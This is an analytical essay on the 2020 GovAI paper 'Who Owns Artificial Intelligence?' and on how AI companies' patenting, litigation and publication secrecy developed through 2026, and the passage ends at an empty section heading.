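# "Who Owns Artificial Intelligence?": The 2020 GovAI Paper on AI Companies' Intellectual Property Strategies

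## What the 2020 paper asked and what evidence it used

Intellectual property law gives people and firms rights over what they invent or write. A company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) must decide whether to patent each technique it develops, publish it, release the code under a licence, or keep it secret. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, asked how the leading developers were making that decision, what governments wanted from patent law, and what the companies' choices and governments' aims might lead to.

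Nathan Calvin and Jade Leung wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, paid for it. The paper is 15 pages long, excluding references. Its cover is dated February 2020, but the authors consulted one source on 5 April, so they must have finished the text a little later. They call the analysis "preliminary" in both the subtitle and the conclusion.

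Their reason for thinking the subject mattered came from biotechnology. In the 1990s American courts let firms patent a wider range of biological compounds and processes. Private investment followed, but firms also gained ownership of what had been basic academic research, and they grew more secretive to protect it. Calvin and Leung thought that changes in patent law and strategy might affect AI just as much. (Despite the title, the paper is about control over techniques. Who ends up with the profits from AI hardly comes up.)

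### Patent it, publish it or keep it quiet

Suppose a company's engineers find a way to train a language model with half the usual computing power.

The company could patent the method. It would file an application explaining how the method works, and the patent office would publish that explanation, so the method would no longer be secret. If the office granted the patent, the company could stop anyone else in that country from using the method for 20 years from the filing date. It would have to apply separately in other countries. In the US fee table that Calvin and Leung reprint, a large company owes $1,600, $3,600 and $7,400 at set points over a patent's life, a total of $12,600 before legal fees. The office could also refuse the application, since US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas. Even if the patent were granted, a rival could use the method inside its own data centre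 without anyone outside noticing.

The company could instead publish a paper and release the code under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the code, sometimes with conditions. It would give up licence fees and its head start, but gain a better reputation among researchers, who tend to want to publish. It might also gain some customers who try the free code and then rent the company's computers to run it.

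The last option is to treat the method as a trade secret, which is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it confidential. This protection requires no fees and never expires. But the company has no claim against a rival who works out the same method independently, and any engineer who leaves could disclose it. Waymo's suit against Uber over self-driving cars concerned trade secrets of this kind.

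A company can also patent a method and then give it away. Calvin and Leung found that the big developers routinely did this.

### The puzzle

Microsoft held more American machine learning patents than anyone else, and it also shared source code for machine learning methods. Calvin and Leung found that Amazon, Google, IBM, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent also both held machine learning patents and shared code. Even more oddly, some of these firms had asked the US Supreme Court to make software harder to patent.

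Google (2014) and ten co-signatories, among them Amazon, Facebook, Netflix and Verizon, filed a brief in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, a case about a patent on using a computer as the intermediary in financial trades. The signatories wrote that abstract software patents "have become a plague on computer-related industries". They argued that it is easy to think of something a computer might do but hard to build it, so a patent on the idea alone blocks everyone who would have built it differently. They cited an estimate that the US issued about 2,000 software patents in 1980 and 40,000 in 2009, and another that owners took software patents to court eight times as often as other patents.

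The brief is more compatible with holding many patents than Calvin and Leung's short quotation from it suggests. Its signatories open by mentioning that they hold patents, and they accept that a specific way of carrying out an idea may deserve one. A company could believe all of that and still patent a particular training method without contradicting itself. Microsoft and IBM, the largest holders in the patent counts the paper relies on, did not sign the brief. The full puzzle of companies that patent heavily, share freely and lobby against software patents applies to Google and Amazon.

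Calvin and Leung argue that firms patent so they can threaten to countersue rivals who might sue them, and that they publish because researchers and customers reward it.

The paper then sketches three futures. In the first, open research continues and the fear of countersuits deters lawsuits. In the second, a company starts suing, perhaps a struggling giant or a patent assertion company (a firm that makes its money from licensing and lawsuits and sells no product), and developers turn to secrecy. In the third, developers license their patents to one another through a pool, possibly on ethical conditions. Calvin and Leung describe these scenarios as "illustrative rather than predictive" and allow for mixtures. They promise "some tentative predictions" in their summary but attach no probabilities or dates, so the scenarios can't be scored as forecasts.

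### What the authors had to go on

Calvin and Leung worked from press reports, company statements, court decisions and other people's patent counts, and collected no data of their own. That seems a reasonable way to start on a subject with little literature, though in places the paper relies heavily on a single article. Its account of what Google, Facebook and IBM intended to do with their AI patents, for instance, depends on what company representatives told *Wired* for one story in July 2018.

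The bigger gap in the evidence is trade secrets. The paper lists them among the main tools that AI developers use, but the authors note in a footnote that they did not investigate them because the information is "particularly difficult to obtain". That is a reasonable limit, but companies leave a record only of the methods they patent or publish, so a survey of those records will tend to make the industry look more open than it is. This evidence is not enough to tell how large the error might be.

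The rankings of patent holders come from *Some Facts of High-Tech Patenting* (Webb, Short and colleagues, 2018), which searched US patent documents published up to February 2018. It counted a patent as machine learning if the title or abstract contained "machine learning", "supervised learning", or the name or initials of the support vector machine, an older statistical technique. For neural networks, it searched for "neural network". From 2000 to 2015, Microsoft led the machine learning list with 153 patents, ahead of IBM (117) and Google (66). IBM led the neural network list with 112, ahead of Google (78) and Microsoft (48).

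These numbers are tiny compared with the 83,530 US patents of all kinds that IBM received in the same period. They are also rough. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet matched subsidiaries to their parent companies (Microsoft's licensing arm is listed separately, with another 53 machine learning patents) and that many applications from 2015 were still pending when they counted. A keyword search also misses any patent that doesn't use the keywords.

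Facebook, Baidu and Tencent appear in neither top ten, so these rankings don't support the claim Calvin and Leung cite them for, that all three are prolific holders of AI patents. The claim may still have been right about Baidu and Tencent, since the data cover only US patents and later worldwide counts put both near the top.

### Counting Chinese patents

A patent count measures how many applications succeeded, not how good the inventions were, and Calvin and Leung devote a box to this difference. They give reasons to doubt that China's lead over the US in new applications for patents on deep learning (the use of large neural networks) was a sign of approaching Chinese superiority, as some observers believed.

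Many Chinese patents are "utility models", a category that the US lacks. A utility model needs a smaller inventive step than an ordinary invention patent, gets a lighter examination and lasts ten years. (Calvin and Leung compare this with 21 years for an American patent, but the correct figure has been 20 years from filing since 1995.) Chinese governments also paid researchers to file patents, regardless of the invention's merit. Many owners soon stopped paying to keep their patents alive. The box gives discard rates of 61% for utility models and 37% for invention patents in China, compared with 15% in the US.

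The discard rates come from Bloomberg's *China Claims More Patents Than Any Country* (2018), and they can bear less than the paper puts on them. They cover every Chinese patent granted in 2013, in all fields of technology, with no separate figure for AI. The fee schedules differ too. A Chinese owner pays every year, while an American owner faces a first renewal fee only after three and a half years, so by the time of the comparison the Chinese owner had had several occasions to give up and the American one. Bloomberg even named AI as a sector that China's support for patents had strengthened. The paper also states that invention patents make up 23% of Chinese holdings, when that was their share of the patents granted in 2017. (Their share of holdings was presumably higher, since owners abandon them less often.)

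IPWatchdog's *Weak Chinese Patent Applications and China's Burgeoning Patent System* (2018), a reply to the Bloomberg article, treated the high lapse rates as the natural result of building a patent system almost from nothing. Calvin and Leung instead conclude that many Chinese researchers file AI patents for the incentives without believing in the invention. That may be true, but the lapse rates can't establish it.

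### The counts since 2020

The gap in volume has since grown. In 2024, China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide (97,990) and the US for 12.1% (15,920), according to *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, CIW's news report on Stanford University's annual AI Index.

Those shares imply a world total of about 132,000. IFI CLAIMS, a patent data firm, describes the field as growing fast, yet its *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports only 107,279 for the following year. The two sources must define AI differently. Rankings of owners also differ between sources. For generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, ranks the Japanese group SoftBank first and Google seventh. IFI CLAIMS's *IFI Insights* (2026), which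 counts applications, ranks Google first.

Studies disagree about whether AI makes up a larger share of patents in the United States than in China. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of patents granted from 2010 to 2023, puts AI at 2% of China's patents and 9% of America's. But its figure for China is based on a total of 14.7 million patents, which is so large that it probably includes utility models and designs. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, compared AI grants with all grants at each country's patent office and found that the two countries' shares were similar.

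Researchers have also got better at measuring patent quality, which the 2020 box needed. One measure is the number of forward citations, or references to a patent in later patents. According to CIW, the US gets more than half of all forward citations to AI patents, despite its small share of recent grants. This is good evidence of influence, but older patents have had more time to be cited, and *Owning the Intelligence* notes that inventors in both countries tend to cite their compatriots.

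Fang and colleagues tried to test the value of AI patents more directly. They first trained a language model to recognise AI patents. About 97% of the patents it picks out are about AI, and it finds about 91% of all AI patents, a large improvement on a keyword search. Then they looked at how share prices moved when a company received a patent. Investors valued AI patents above other patents in both countries, and Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that Chinese AI patents contain real innovation.

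This is limited evidence against the idea that most Chinese AI patents are filed to collect subsidies. The premium compares AI patents with other patents in the same country, so a Chinese AI patent could be worth more than the average Chinese patent and still be worth little next to an American one. The premium also can't be measured for universities, which have no share price, and Chinese universities fill many of the top places in the *Owning the Intelligence* ranking. Doubts are also strongest about these universities' patents. Dan Wang, a China analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Fortune (2026) that few Chinese university patents reach the market and that few Chinese patents are filed abroad. Filing abroad matters for ownership because a patent that exists only in China doesn't prevent anyone in California from using the invention.

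Several of the best-known AI developers do little patenting. By IFI CLAIMS's count, Samsung filed 2,162 AI patent applications in 2025, Huawei 1,822 and Google 1,672. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed 35, and its rival Anthropic filed 8. Some recent filings may be missing because the US patent office publishes applications only after 18 months. IFI found no patents at all for Elon Musk's company xAI, and none covering the technology of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. IFI was not surprised by the result for xAI, because Musk has long preferred open source and trade secrets.

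## Google DeepMind's patents and the threat of countersuit

Calvin and Leung explain patents on freely shared methods mainly as a deterrent. A company with many products almost certainly infringes some of its rivals' patents, often without knowing it. A rival can sue at little risk if the company holds no patents of its own, but if it holds thousands, the rival probably infringes some of them and has to expect a countersuit. Lawyers call it defensive patenting when a company holds patents to deter lawsuits and doesn't mean to sue first.

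At a 2013 symposium, Suzanne Michel, then senior patent counsel at Google, said of the situation, "It is called mutually assured destruction." Michel added that a company can't simply declare itself open source and leave the patent system, and that it needs a massive portfolio because everyone else is building one.

Suppose, for illustration, that winning a patent suit against a large AI developer brings in 100, losing the countersuit costs 80, and legal bills come to 30. A second large developer would lose 10 by suing, so it wouldn't sue. A patent assertion company sells nothing, so the defendant has nothing to countersue over, and the company would gain 70 by suing.

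| Who sues whom (invented numbers) | Gain | Loss to countersuit | Legal costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer sues large developer | 100 | 80 | 30 | −10 |
| Declining giant with few products to attack sues large developer | 100 | 20 | 30 | +50 |
| Patent assertion company sues large developer | 100 | 0 | 30 | +70 |
| Large developer sues young company with no patents | 100 | 0 | 30 | +70 |

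Calvin and Leung worried about IBM, which had many AI patents and a struggling core business. They don't discuss the case of a young company with no patents to countersue with, which has since become more interesting. Google files far more AI patent applications than OpenAI or Anthropic, and since 2019 it has held a US patent on the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. If only the fear of a countersuit were holding Google back, it would probably have sued OpenAI by now, but no such suit is publicly known. Google may doubt that the patent would survive a trial, or it may not want to lose the goodwill of researchers.

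### What the phone wars show

Calvin and Leung take their main example from smartphones. They write that in 2011 Apple and Google each spent more on patent litigation than on research and development, a sum in the billions. That sum almost certainly includes patents the companies bought, and so overstates the cost of litigation, since lawyers' fees alone would hardly reach billions in a year.

That same year, Google agreed to buy the phone maker Motorola for about $12 billion. Market analysts said it mainly wanted Motorola's patents. Calvin and Leung suggest that if Google had owned those patents before its fight with Apple began, the threat of retaliation might have prevented the lawsuits.

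This seems doubtful, because Motorola itself owned the patents in 2010, and it and Apple still sued each other that year. The phone wars are better evidence that large portfolios can fail to prevent lawsuits. They fail when the gain is large enough. If the gain in the example rises from 100 to 150, one large developer comes out 40 ahead by suing another.

Keeping a portfolio is cheap by comparison. Google had more than 50,000 active patents. Renewal fees of $12,600 each come to $630 million, or a little over $30 million a year across a 20-year patent life, which agrees with Calvin and Leung's estimate of tens of millions. Obtaining the patents costs extra.

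When *Wired* asked about their new AI patent filings in 2018, spokespeople for Google and its laboratory DeepMind said they hold patents "defensively, not with the intent to start fights with others". The statement doesn't bind Google, and a company planning to sue might well have given the same answer. Facebook said only that its filings did not indicate "current or future plans".

### Patent eligibility after *Alice*

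A countersuit can't deter a plaintiff that sells nothing. The risk of losing its patent in court might deter such a plaintiff, and here Calvin and Leung give a lot of weight to patent eligibility, the rule on which kinds of invention can be patented.

In *Alice* (2014), where Google and its co-signatories filed their brief, the Supreme Court struck down the financial-trading patent. Since then, American courts have asked whether a patent claim amounts to an abstract idea, such as a business practice or a piece of mathematics, and if so, whether it adds anything inventive beyond telling a computer to carry the idea out. Machine learning consists largely of mathematics, so Calvin and Leung expected courts or the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the patent office's own tribunal, to invalidate many broad AI patents.

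With these invented numbers, the eligibility rule mainly affects plaintiffs with no products. If *p* is the chance that a patent survives, a patent assertion company can expect 100*p* − 30 from a suit, so it stops suing once *p* drops below 30%. When two large developers hold patents that are equally likely to survive, a lower *p* reduces both the gain from suing and the loss from a countersuit, and the expected result is 20*p* − 30. That is negative for any *p*, so the rule doesn't change whether they sue each other.

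To support their expectation, Calvin and Leung write that in recent years the office "initially rejected" over 90% of American AI applications, many of them as abstract ideas, compared with an overall rejection rate of 48%.

These figures describe different stages. After a first rejection, the applicant usually argues with the examiner or narrows the claims, and often gets a patent in the end. First rejections are common in every field. The 48% comes from a 2015 study by Michael Carley, Deepak Hegde and Alan Marco of the probability of receiving a patent, and it appears to count applications that ultimately failed. If AI applicants overcame just 47% of their first rejections, their final failure rate would also be 48%. So the comparison can't show that AI patents were unusually hard to get.

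Alexis Cohen, a patent lawyer at Sidley Austin, writes in Bloomberg Law's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026) that the US patent office granted 426 patents in the class covering machine learning and neural networks in 2008, and more than 32,000 in 2025. But plaintiffs filed only 53 lawsuits over patents in that class in 2025, some of them about things like detecting vaping or analysing heart scans.

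Cohen's account of how such suits end is better support for Calvin and Leung than the rejection rates are. In the large majority of cases that have reached an outcome in court, the parties settled, the plaintiff withdrew, or the accused company proved the patent invalid. Before the patent office's board, owners at least partly win most of the time. The board's reviews mostly concern whether an invention was new and not obvious, whereas courts also consider eligibility. Cohen infers that eligibility is the greater weakness of these patents. (Settlements muddy this a little, since a company may pay to settle a weak claim.)

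### *Ex parte Desjardins*

The patent office's leadership has since used a DeepMind patent application to try to make AI patents easier to defend on eligibility.

The invention addresses "catastrophic forgetting", in which training a neural network on a new task makes it forget an earlier one. A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the second round of training overwrites numbers that the first task needed. James Kirkpatrick, Razvan Pascanu and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published a remedy in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016).

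Their method first estimates how much each parameter matters to the old task. It then trains the network on the new task, with a penalty for moving any parameter away from its old value, and the penalty is heavier for parameters that matter more:

total error = error on the new task + strength × the sum, over all parameters, of importance × (new value − old value)²

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two parameters both stood at 1.0 after the first task, that their importances are 100 and 1, and that the strength is 1. Moving the more important parameter to 1.5 adds a penalty of 25, while moving the other just as far adds 0.25. Training will therefore mostly change the second parameter and leave the first roughly where it was.

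The case is named after Guillaume Desjardins, one of the paper's authors, and the application claims much the same method in more general terms. It covers rating each parameter's importance to the first task and then training on the second with a penalty based on those ratings, so a rival that used a somewhat different formula for importance might still infringe. Publication didn't rule out a patent, since American law lets inventors publish up to a year before they apply. DeepMind published the method and then fought for the right to stop others from using it, a clear example of the behaviour that puzzled Calvin and Leung.

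Eligibility was at issue because the board, hearing DeepMind's appeal, had decided on its own initiative that the claims were an abstract idea. On 26 September 2025, a review panel under John Squires, who had become director of the patent office a week earlier, threw out that decision. *Director Squires Takes Aim § 101 Rejections* (Crouch, 2025) reported that Squires complained the board had "essentially equated any machine learning with an unpatentable 'algorithm'" and warned that excluding AI from the patent system would endanger American leadership in the field.

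The panel agreed with the board that the claims contain mathematics but disagreed about whether they do anything more. Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, a memo to the office's examiners, explains that the panel found that the claims improve how the model itself works. The model can learn new tasks while keeping its old skills, and the system is simpler and needs less storage. These improvements were enough to turn the mathematics into a practical application, which is eligible for a patent.

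The office made the decision precedential on 4 November 2025, and Kim added it to the examiners' manual in a memo of 5 December. Kim insists that this does not change practice, because a federal appeals court had already held in *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016) that software can improve a computer just as hardware can. Crouch read the decision as a signal to examiners to issue fewer eligibility rejections. These readings are compatible, since examiners can apply the same precedents more leniently after their director has publicly criticized a panel for being too strict.

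Under the manual, an application still has to describe the improvement in enough detail for a skilled reader to recognise it, and the claim has to include the steps that produce the improvement. An applicant who merely asserts that a method makes models better should fail.

DeepMind also didn't get a patent, because the board had separately upheld a rejection of the claims as obvious and the September decision left that rejection in place. Squires wrote that the rules on novelty, obviousness and adequate description are the proper tools for limiting patents.

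The patent office's view also does not bind the courts, which hear infringement suits. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), as Bloomberg Law notes, the federal appeals court for patents held that applying generic machine learning in a particular setting does not on its own make a claim eligible. Together, the two decisions favour companies that improve machine learning itself, such as DeepMind and its competitors, over companies that apply ordinary machine learning to a new business.

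But stronger patents may not help them much. If a more lenient rule raised a patent's chance of survival from 25% to 50% in the invented example, two large developers would still have no reason to sue each other, but the patent assertion company would go from an expected loss of 5 to an expected gain of 20. If courts follow the patent office, DeepMind's legal win may mostly benefit people who want to sue companies like it.

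### Who sued in 2026

On 31 August 2026, Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI in the Eastern District of Texas over five patents (Quinn, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*). On 12 November, Flinn AI Technologies sued both OpenAI and Anthropic in Delaware. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* describes the plaintiff in the Anthropic case as a Texas technology company.

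*Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) is the fullest account of the Flinn suits. ChatGPT wrote the analysis from the two complaints, although its maker, OpenAI, is one of the defendants. Flinn asserts the same five patents in both cases. They contain 1,080 claims, but Flinn has so far accused the defendants of infringing only a few. The complaints cover a very large part of what modern AI models do, including reasoning, memory, searching documents and writing code.

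The dispute centres on attention, a technique that gives more weight to the parts of a network's input that matter most for the next step. The patents stem from applications filed in August 2015 and January 2016, before Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. But Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already published an attention method for machine translation in 2014. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably argue that whatever the patents share with today's models was known before Flinn applied. When Hetzscholdt's analysis appeared, a day after the filing, no court had ruled on infringement or validity in either case.

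The two plaintiffs are enforcing patents by the same inventors. Patent Leaderboard's *Naomi Felina Moneypenny*, a web page that lists patents by inventor, names Moneypenny and Steven Flinn on a dozen 2025 patents for "iterative attention-based" neural networks, the subject of the Flinn suits. It also names them on two of the patents in the Many Worlds suit, one for a conversational system and one for a search method. Patent Leaderboard lists both on a third Many Worlds patent, from 2014. The patent office granted all of these before the *Desjardins* decision, so the new leniency can't explain why they were granted.

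It isn't publicly clear who owns either company or whether either sells a product, so it would be premature to call them patent assertion companies. A firm that the inventors run to commercialise their own work would differ from one that buys other people's patents, even if OpenAI couldn't threaten either with a countersuit.

SpeedNIC, a patent licensing firm, is a clearer case of the business model that Calvin and Leung feared. In April 2026 it sued Nvidia and Dell over networking and AI products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, Dell Hit With Patent Suit Over Computer Processing Tech* (2026). Its five patents originally belonged to another company, Chelsio Communications.

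*Who Owns Artificial Intelligence?* mentions universities as possible victims of patent suits, because American law has no general exemption for academic research, but it does not foresee them as plaintiffs. Between May and early December 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filed three patent suits, two against Microsoft and one against Amazon, as Robert (2026) reported in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?*. The latest concerns an open-source chip in Microsoft's data centres; giving a design away is no defence against someone else's patent on it. In July, the University of Tennessee Research Foundation, a nonprofit that licenses the university's inventions, sued Anthropic over neural network patents. Anthropic has little to countersue over because the foundation does not sell a competing AI product.

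The Tennessee case was probably not the first patent suit against Anthropic, although Blake Brittain of Reuters wrote that it was thought to be. GreyB's docket listing for *Yonce v. Openai, LP* shows a patent case from October 2025 in which Anthropic appears alongside OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

In June 2026 the legal software company AI.Law sued its competitor Eve Legal over a patent on turning unstructured material into legal documents, according to ABA Journal's *AI.Law sues competitor Eve Legal for alleged patent infringement*. Neither company is a leading AI developer. The leading developers have sued one another over trade secrets (xAI and Apple have both sued OpenAI, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports), but no patent suit between two of them is publicly known. This is what one would expect from Calvin and Leung's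 argument, although Google's restraint towards OpenAI suggests that the threat of countersuits is only part of the reason.

The suits have not visibly harmed the developers so far. In May 2026 a court dismissed one that a company called MITII had brought against OpenAI, and the terms of the dismissal prevent MITII from suing OpenAI again over the same claims. MITII's patents remain valid, as the patent data firm PatSnap points out, so MITII could still sue others over them.

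Patent lawyers expect many more cases. Robert quotes Christian Hurt, a litigator at Finnegan, who foresees a wave like the one that followed the internet boom. Cohen points to smartphones, where lawsuits multiplied several years after the products went on sale. Lawyers who handle patent disputes have an interest in predicting more of them, but the delay is a real pattern, so the small number of suits in 2025 is weak evidence that patent suits over AI will stay rare.

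## From open publication to secrecy at Apple, DeepMind and OpenAI

Calvin and Leung warned that AI companies might publish less if patent suits broke out among them. The leading developers started hiding their methods in 2023, well before the patent suits of 2025 and 2026.

### Why companies gave research away

On Calvin and Leung's account, openness brought companies researchers and customers.

"Who Owns Artificial Intelligence?" uses Apple as its example of how researchers can push a company toward openness. Apple has long guarded its plans closely, which helps to stop others copying its hardware designs. But the best machine learning researchers wanted to publish, and Apple's rivals let them. In 2017 Apple gave way, starting a machine learning journal and allowing its staff to present their findings at NeurIPS and ICML, the field's main conferences.

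The pressure on Apple to publish depended on its rivals letting their researchers publish. If every large lab stopped publishing, researchers who wanted to publish would have few better options outside universities, and secrecy would do each lab much less harm.

The paper's example of using openness to attract customers is TensorFlow, Google's free software for building machine learning models. Google hoped that people who built something with TensorFlow would then pay to run it on Google Cloud, though they could also run it on Amazon's or Microsoft's computers. Google's cloud business was well behind Amazon's and Microsoft's. In 2018 it earned $4 billion, compared with $25 billion at Amazon and $23 billion at Microsoft (whose figure also covers business subscriptions to Office). Calvin and Leung also mention Rekognition, Amazon's image recognition software, which customers can use only on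 Amazon's cloud. But Rekognition is a paid service, so it is an example of locking customers in and has little to do with openness.

The customer argument applies to tools and models that people can run themselves, but it gives a company no reason to explain how it trained a model that it sells access to.

### How patents were supposed to end it

In Calvin and Leung's second scenario, patent suits push developers into secrecy. They take part of the reasoning from *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then directed the institute where they worked. For example, a company might publish the first three steps of a new training method before working out the fourth. A rival could read the paper, find the fourth step and patent the result. The company would then need the rival's permission to finish its own project, and would probably keep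 its early steps secret next time.

Calvin and Leung add that if a company publishes a model built with someone else's patented method, the patent's owner can use the publication as evidence in a lawsuit.

Both effects are plausible, but patents can also encourage publication. Nobody can validly patent what someone else has already published, so a company that fears a rival's patents has a reason to publish early. Calvin and Leung leave this out of the scenario.

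Most of Bostrom's paper is about whether openness is good for the world, and his answer depends on what a developer shares. Openness about safety techniques and goals looks beneficial, but sharing source code and scientific results could make the race to build advanced AI so close that a developer who stopped to take precautions would lose. This argument for secrecy doesn't involve patents.

### GPT-4 and the DeepMind embargo

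OpenAI made a similar argument in March 2023, when it released GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers what the model can do and where it fails. The report contains little about how OpenAI built GPT-4, beyond the fact that it is a transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict text and then adjusted with human feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the make-up of the data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it would give more details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

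The statement doesn't separate the two motives, and a company that mainly wanted to protect its lead would also have good reason to mention safety. Anthropic was more explicit. It told Albergotti (*Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, 2024) that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back capabilities findings for competitive reasons. This distinction is close to Bostrom's, but Anthropic's stated reason for it was commercial.

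Albergotti dates the wider change to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. For about a decade, technology companies had recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT, the top AI companies asked employees to keep their results secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Meta was the exception at the time. When Albergotti asked the chief executive of one major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive seemed to find the question absurd. Daniel Zhang of Stanford, who helped set up an index of AI companies' transparency, told Albergotti that the big companies still published many papers, but that the papers were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked. A count of papers could therefore miss the change.

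In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The aim was to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

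The stricter review may matter more than the six-month delay, since a delayed paper can still be published. The delay would give Google time to file for patents in Europe, where publishing first normally rules out a patent, although the reports don't give this as a motive. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which summarises the same report, former researchers described DeepMind holding back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting techniques can't be the whole explanation, because a paper on OpenAI's weaknesses reveals no Google technique.

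### Measuring the retreat

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no measures of what they disclose about their flagship models. The measures cover the data and computing power that go into a model, its properties and release, and its use and effects on society. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, training computation, how people use their models and the effects of that use.

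The fall is smaller than it looks. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the measures and scored four companies for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which landed in the bottom half. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49, which removes roughly half of the apparent fall. The researchers also gathered information differently. In 2024 the companies they scored submitted reports, often with facts they had never published before. In 2025 six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, submitted nothing that could be used for scoring, and the researchers searched for the information themselves.

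Mistral and Meta accounted for most of the decline among returning companies, losing 37 and 29 points, while OpenAI lost 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Part of the decline clearly reflects companies disclosing less. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computation and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took the matter up.

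The index measures corporate disclosure broadly, and much of it has nothing to do with publishing research. For example, it scores companies on whether they explain their usage policies and report their water use, neither of which would help a researcher much in understanding how a model works.

One result fits the part of Calvin and Leung's argument about customers. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM (scored 95), Writer and AI21 Labs, disclosed far more than companies that sell to consumers. Business customers may ask harder questions before they buy. However, Wan and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency.

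### Competition or lawsuits?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the former DeepMind researchers didn't mention patents in their explanations. The dates also make patent suits an unlikely cause. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details about four months after ChatGPT came out, when it had a commercial lead to protect and the recent wave of patent suits against it was still years away. Competition explains the timing without any hidden motive, though companies could have been anticipating lawsuits, and a company worried about infringing patents would be unwise to say so.

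Copyright is a more promising legal explanation, at least for training data. Authors and publishers have sued AI developers for training on their works, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A developer that lists its data sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. This is the second mechanism in Calvin and Leung's scenario, applied to a different branch of intellectual property law. Copyright can't explain why companies also hide the size of their models or how much computation they used.

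### Does secrecy drive researchers away?

If Apple's experience still applied, secretive labs would struggle to hire, and DeepMind seems at first to be struggling for this reason. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical staff work, used public information from August 2026 to follow 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it made 49% of all such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

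| Company | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Share of people leaving DeepMind in the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | – |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | 21% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |

About 39% of the people who left went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which is a problem for the idea that people left in order to publish. In 2024 Albergotti found that OpenAI released very little about its most advanced work and that Anthropic was holding back its capabilities research. In the 2025 transparency index, both were in the middle group, which averaged 36 out of 100. Anthropic is the more open of the two, since it disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more, and its published safety research may well attract people who want to work on safety. But either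 company would have been an odd choice for someone who left DeepMind to publish new training methods.

Nolan's interviews with current and former staff suggest other reasons for leaving. Meta and Microsoft were offering large sums in cash, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before a stock market listing. Morale at DeepMind was sinking, and staff were frustrated with Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 were suddenly "asked to build products for Google". Researchers might dislike that change even if they were completely free to publish.

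The ratio of hires to departures is also a poor measure of how happy researchers are, because it depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose that Anthropic and DeepMind each started a year with 100 technical staff and lost 10. To grow by 152%, Anthropic would have to hire 162 people, or about 16 for each departure. To grow by 27%, DeepMind would have to hire only 37, or fewer than four for each departure. Some of the decline in DeepMind's ratio since 2023 may therefore reflect slower hiring. Nolan also gives only the first and last values of DeepMind's ratio, which isn't enough to tell whether it fell faster after the embargo.

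DeepMind may have lost some researchers because of its tighter rules, but they don't seem to be the main reason it is losing ground. Apple had to open up its research in 2017 because its competitors published theirs. A lab that restricts publication today is competing with labs that also restrict it and can offer researchers valuable shares and work on the most capable models.

### Open weights without open methods

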